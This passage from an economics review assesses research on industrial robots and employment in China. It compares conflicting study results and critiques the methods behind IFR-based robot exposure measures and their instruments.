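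The best explanation for the different results seems to be that the studies count different people, though this is still conjecture. Giuntella and colleagues count people who retire early or stop looking for work as losses. Lin and Li divide by the economically active population, which excludes them. Qi and colleagues include only migrants who are still living away from home. A single city could produce all three results in the same year, but no team has applied one model to all three groups.

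If robots drew employed migrants away from neighboring cities, local employment rates could rise without any new jobs. Qi and colleagues tested for this directly in three ways. They kept only migrants who had moved within their own city, checked employment rates in the province's other cities, and used models that allow for effects on neighbors. They still found a local gain, and they found no harm to other cities.

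These tests deal well with movement between cities, but they don't cover migrants who lose their jobs and return to their villages. Those migrants drop out of the survey, which raises the employment rate among those who remain. Giuntella and Wang found that migrants' share of the population fell in provinces with more robots, which is consistent with such departures.

China's manufacturing exports grew by 30% in 2010 and shrank by 7% in 2016. A city that made electronics for foreign buyers would have had both high robot exposure and falling orders, so a researcher could easily attribute job losses to robots when falling orders had caused them. Giuntella and Wang found that their result held when they controlled for production moving abroad, which is different from controlling for weak foreign demand.

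In the draft paper *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) examined the slowdown itself. They compared cities that lost exports between 2010 and 2016 according to how many robots each had imported at the start. For a city with the average export shock, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of robot use left employment about 0.16 percentage points higher. Firms in the cities with more robots made up for lost exports by selling more in China. Ma and colleagues found little support for migration as an alternative explanation.

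For the same years, Giuntella and colleagues found that robots reduced employment, while Ma and colleagues found that robots protected jobs. The results may differ partly because Ma's team used customs records of robots that local firms had bought, while Giuntella's team estimated exposure from each city's earlier mix of industries. Studies of firms also disagree depending on which kind of measure they use. In addition, Ma's team estimated only how much robots reduced the harm from falling exports, and a city could have benefited in that way and still lost jobs to robots overall.

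## How reliable are exposure measures built on IFR data?

Exposure measures show fairly well which Chinese industries adopted robots and when. They are much weaker evidence about individual firms, because the robot counts behind them are not broken down by firm, and a common version of the method removes nearly all the firm-level detail. Most of the published criticism concerns the IFR database or studies of other countries, so applying that criticism to China usually requires some inference.

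### What the IFR counts

Robot makers report their sales to the IFR voluntarily, and the trade body compiles the figures mainly for its own members. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2022) describe this process in *Tracking the Rise of Robots*, a guide that the IFR recommends on its *Global robot statistics* page. Many of the figures are shipments, so they can include robots still in a warehouse at the end of the year. The data exclude robots that a company builds for its own use.

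The IFR counts every robot as one, whatever its size or ability. Jurkat, Klump and Schneider (2021) put the average price of a robot in 2019 at about $32,000 in China, $22,000 in South Korea and $53,000 in North America. The Chinese average, an IFR estimate, had halved since 2009. Smaller models have lowered prices in recent years, so some of the growth in Chinese exposure may come from machines that each replace fewer workers. Technical progress has the opposite effect, because one new robot may do work that once took several.

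Matching robots to workers by industry also causes errors. The IFR counts robots that make car tires under car parts, but standard industrial statistics count tire workers under rubber. Unless researchers correct for this, they will understate robots per worker in the rubber industry and overstate it in the car industry.

The IFR also doesn't observe when factories scrap their robots. It assumes that each one works for 12 years and is then retired. Many economists write off a fixed share of the stock every year, and Lin and Li chose 10%. Of 1,000 robots installed today, the IFR would count all 1,000 after ten years, while Lin and Li would count 349. The true service life is uncertain. An early pilot study suggested 15 years, but German and American tax rules use five or six. The choice of assumption probably matters less in China than elsewhere because most robots there are new, and Lin and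 Li's results held at other depreciation rates.

### Robots without an industry

About 30% of the robots in the IFR data have no recorded industry, according to Lin and Li. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the same figure for their data on the United States and Europe, so it may not describe China. In China, the share ranged from 18% to 100% between 1993 and 2019 and averaged 59%, according to Jurkat and colleagues. That average includes early years for which the IFR had no Chinese industry figures, so it overstates the problem for the 2010s.

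Lin and Li, like Acemoglu and Restrepo, divide the unclassified robots among industries in proportion to the classified ones. Suppose the industry is known for 700 robots, including 350 in cars and 70 in food, and unknown for another 300. Cars get 150 of the 300 and food gets 30, which brings them to 500 and 100. Both figures rise by 43%, so cars still have five times as many robots as food. The adjustment corrects the total but adds no information about which industries received the unclassified robots. In a model that uses the logarithm of exposure, year fixed effects completely remove the adjustment's effect.

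Proportional spreading is inaccurate if the unclassified robots went to a different mix of industries from the rest, and one of the IFR's rules makes that likely. To protect its members' business secrets, the IFR withholds any installation figure that comes from fewer than four companies and moves those robots to an "unspecified" category. The industry that installed them then shows no new robots for that year. This is most likely to happen to industries with few robot suppliers, but proportional spreading would assign most of their robots to big users such as carmakers.

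The rule applies to installations from 2014 on, partway through the 2011–2019 period that Song and Zuoma studied. It doesn't affect the IFR's own stock figures, so it matters most to researchers who calculate stocks from yearly installations. Hidden figures are probably rare in a market as large as China's, but nobody can check this from the published totals.

### Growth that looks like automation

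Acemoglu and Restrepo subtract the robots that an industry would have added by growing. The formulas used by Song and Zuoma and by Lin and Li omit this step. If an industry has 10 robots per 1,000 workers and its output, workforce and robots all double, these two formulas raise its exposure to 20, even though it makes its products the same way as before. This happens because they still divide by the old workforce. Acemoglu and Restrepo's version would show no increase.

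Leaving out the adjustment for output growth makes robots look better for jobs than they are, because growing industries hire people. The error is small in industries that started with few robots. Chinese carmakers' exposure rose from 3.6 to 40.2 between 2011 and 2019, and a doubling of output would account for 3.6 of that 36.6 increase. In rubber and plastics, where exposure rose from 19.6 to 67.0, a doubling of output would account for 19.6 of the 47.4 increase.

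### What really varies between firms

Wang and Dong's formula multiplies an industry's robot density by a weight for each firm, based on its share of production workers in an early year. Song and Zuoma use the logarithm of the result and add firm fixed effects. Those two steps cancel most of what the firm's weight was meant to contribute. (This is a new derivation from their formula, not a criticism taken from the literature.)

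The logarithm of a product is a sum:

$$\log(w_i \times d_{jt}) = \log w_i + \log d_{jt}$$

Here *w* is the firm's weight and *d* is the robot density of its industry. The weight never changes, so the firm fixed effect removes the first term and leaves only the industry's density.

When an industry's robot density doubles, one firm's exposure might rise from 12 to 24 and another's from 8 to 16. Both logarithms rise by 0.69, so the regression treats the firms as equally affected. It can show whether employment grew more slowly in industries where robots spread faster, but not whether firms with more production workers lost more jobs than others in the same industry. The same is true of any study that takes the logarithm of this formula and includes firm fixed effects.

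The cancellation is exact for a plain logarithm, but Song and Zuoma seem to add one to exposure first. Their smallest logged value is 0.001, whereas the plain logarithm of any exposure below 1 is negative. With one added, the two firms' values still rise by almost the same amount, 0.65 and 0.64. The weight matters more at very low exposures. If two firms go from 0.12 to 0.24 and from 0.08 to 0.16, their logged values rise by 0.10 and 0.07, but changes that small have little influence on the overall estimate.

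Adding one also changes which industries appear to have automated most.

| Industry | Exposure in 2011 | Exposure in 2019 | Rise in plain logarithm | Rise after adding one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and furniture | 0.001 | 2.3 | 7.8 | 1.2 |
| Textiles | 0.002 | 0.18 | 4.5 | 0.2 |
| Cars and other transport equipment | 3.6 | 40.2 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Rubber and plastics | 19.6 | 67.0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

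*Calculated from Song and Zuoma's exposure figures, in robots per 1,000 workers.*

With a plain logarithm, furniture makers would appear to be among the decade's leading automators. Adding one before taking the logarithm puts carmakers well ahead of them, which is more sensible, but it also makes the result depend on the unit. If Song and Zuoma had counted robots per 10,000 workers instead of per 1,000, the rise for textiles would have been 1.0 instead of 0.2.

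Song and Zuoma's largest logged value, 7.1, is also odd. It corresponds to about 1,220 robots per 1,000 workers, 18 times the highest industry figure they report, so at least one firm's weight is probably wrong. In this setup, though, the weights make little difference, whether or not they are correct.

### How many independent observations there are

Song and Zuoma have 10,277 observations, but their robot data consist of only 144 figures, one for each of 16 industries in each of nine years. If foreign orders for electronics collapse, hundreds of electronics firms may cut jobs at the same time. Counting each firm as separate evidence about robots would make the result look far more certain than it is.

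They largely guard against this by calculating standard errors that allow for any link between firms in the same industry. Their estimate with the Korean instrument is 0.025 with a standard error of 0.012, a ratio of about 2.1. The usual 5% test requires a ratio above 1.96 in a large sample, but about 2.13 with only 16 industry groups, so the result is borderline. The ratio without the instrument is 2.6, which is above both cutoffs.

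In another version, Song and Zuoma allow for correlated errors only between firms in the same industry and region. The F-statistic for their instrument then rises from about 20 to 208. The lower number is more believable because electronics firms in different regions still share national robot figures.

In *Shift-Share Designs* (2019), Rodrigo Adão, Michal Kolesár and Eduardo Morales showed that the usual standard errors can be misleading. They generated random shocks to American industries and tested whether these appeared to affect local labor markets. A test that should have given a false alarm 5% of the time did so in up to 55% of trials. This happens because places with similar industries receive similar shocks, even if they are far apart.

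Lin and Li apply that paper's correction to their own study and also report standard errors that allow for correlation within each province. For their main estimate of the effect of Chinese robots, the corrected standard error is 0.002 and the provincial one is 0.007. The smaller figure is not very reassuring, because the correction relies on having many industries and Lin and Li have 14. The larger one is safer to use, and with it their result is barely significant.

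In *Quasi-Experimental Shift-Share Research Designs* (2022), Kirill Borusyak, Peter Hull and Xavier Jaravel proved that a shift-share regression across places gives the same coefficient as a suitably weighted regression across industries. A study that relies on industry shocks being as good as random therefore needs many of them, and no single industry should dominate. China's robot data have about 15 manufacturing industries, with cars and electronics far ahead of most others. Neither of these two methods papers is about robots in China, so applying them to the Chinese data is an inference.

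Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, showed what can happen when a few industries have nearly all the robots. They reanalyzed an influential 2018 study by Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which had compared industries across countries and found that robots raised productivity. In the simplest model, the estimated effect on labor productivity fell from 0.66 to 0.02 once Bekhtiar and colleagues dropped industries outside manufacturing, such as farming and education, which had hardly any robots. The original result had come mostly from the contrast between factories and everything else. (The abstract of another version of *Robots at Work?* is milder: with mining kept in the sample as well, the effect halves.)

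This problem doesn't affect studies limited to manufacturers, such as Wang and Dong's and Song and Zuoma's, but it does affect the study by Tian Gaoliang and his colleagues, which includes many firms outside manufacturing.

Bekhtiar also criticized Graetz and Michaels for ranking industries by their growth in robots instead of using the growth itself. The gap between the 5th percentile and the median was 0.09 robots per million hours worked, and the gap between the median and the 95th percentile was 7.8, but a ranking treats the two as equal. The same criticism applies to Lin Ling and her colleagues' study of pension contributions, where some of the 20 ranked steps may likewise represent trivial differences in robot use and others very large ones.

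### Whether foreign robots are a valid instrument

Foreign robot use is a valid instrument only if it affects Chinese jobs solely through robot use in China, but Lin and Li found that it also affects them through trade. When European factories automate, they can make finished goods that Europe used to import from China, which eliminates jobs in China. They may also expand and buy more Chinese parts, which creates jobs there.

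Lin and Li measured both effects for robots in Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Sweden. For each additional foreign robot per 1,000 workers, the share of Chinese cities' economically active people working in manufacturing fell by 0.0136 through finished goods and rose by 0.0277 through parts. Chinese customs records support this explanation. When robot use in a foreign industry rose by one standard deviation, Chinese cities' exports of finished goods to that industry fell by 0.23 standard deviations and their exports of parts rose by 0.04.

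This is the most direct evidence against the instruments that other studies use, though Lin and Li don't present it as a criticism of those studies. It applies most strongly to the instrument Giuntella and colleagues use, which includes the same six countries. The direction of the error is unclear because the two trade effects partly offset each other.

The evidence is less direct for the other instruments, because Lin and Li didn't test Korea or the United States. Qi and colleagues followed Wang and Dong in using American robot adoption as an instrument. They argue that it reflects an industry's technology and is unrelated to whatever else drives robot purchases in China. This argument addresses bias from a Chinese labor shortage, but not from American factories buying less from China after they automate.

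Researchers can defend their results in several ways. Lin and Li built their instrument on developing countries that had about as many robots per worker as China. Their estimate hardly changed, from 0.0125 without the instrument to 0.0137 with it. But these countries can also compete with China for export orders, so this choice only reduces the problem. Lin and Li defend their results better by including the two European trade effects in the same regression, which separates those effects from the effect of Chinese robots. Other researchers could do the same.

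Checks on earlier trends are also common. Lin and Li, like Acemoglu and Restrepo, found that places with high exposure were not on a different path before robots spread. This rules out a long decline or a long boom, but not a shock that coincided with the robots' arrival. Acemoglu and Restrepo acknowledge that their method would fail if the same shock led an industry to adopt robots everywhere. They tested for such shocks, including import competition, and concluded that they did not explain the results.

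A third defense is to leave out the industries with the most robots. Lin and Li removed cars, electronics, and rubber and plastics together, and their results held. This is good evidence that no single industry produced their finding. But the remaining industries have few robots, so it is harder to believe that robots caused such a large rise in factory jobs.

### Robots as a measure of artificial intelligence

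Chinese researchers often present robot exposure as a measure of artificial intelligence (AI). Song and Zuoma list AI as their first keyword and introduce AI and robots together as the basis of "smart manufacturing". Guo Han and Feng Xingyuan use robot exposure in a paper whose title translates as "Wages and labor in the age of artificial intelligence".

The IFR's definition doesn't support using robot exposure as a measure of artificial intelligence, because an industrial robot doesn't have to learn or make decisions. The IFR counts a welding arm that repeats the same programmed path all day, but not software that finds faulty welds in photographs. If a factory adds that software, its industry's measured exposure stays the same.

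Jurkat and colleagues describe the IFR's robot counts as "a proxy for automation in general", but that description is broad because the IFR excludes conveyors and machines built for a single task. Different technologies can also have different effects on jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that other information technology, unlike robots, did not reduce employment or wages. Evidence that robots replaced labor at Chinese manufacturers is therefore of little use for judging the effects of AI that writes reports or computer code, which does different tasks and affects different workers.
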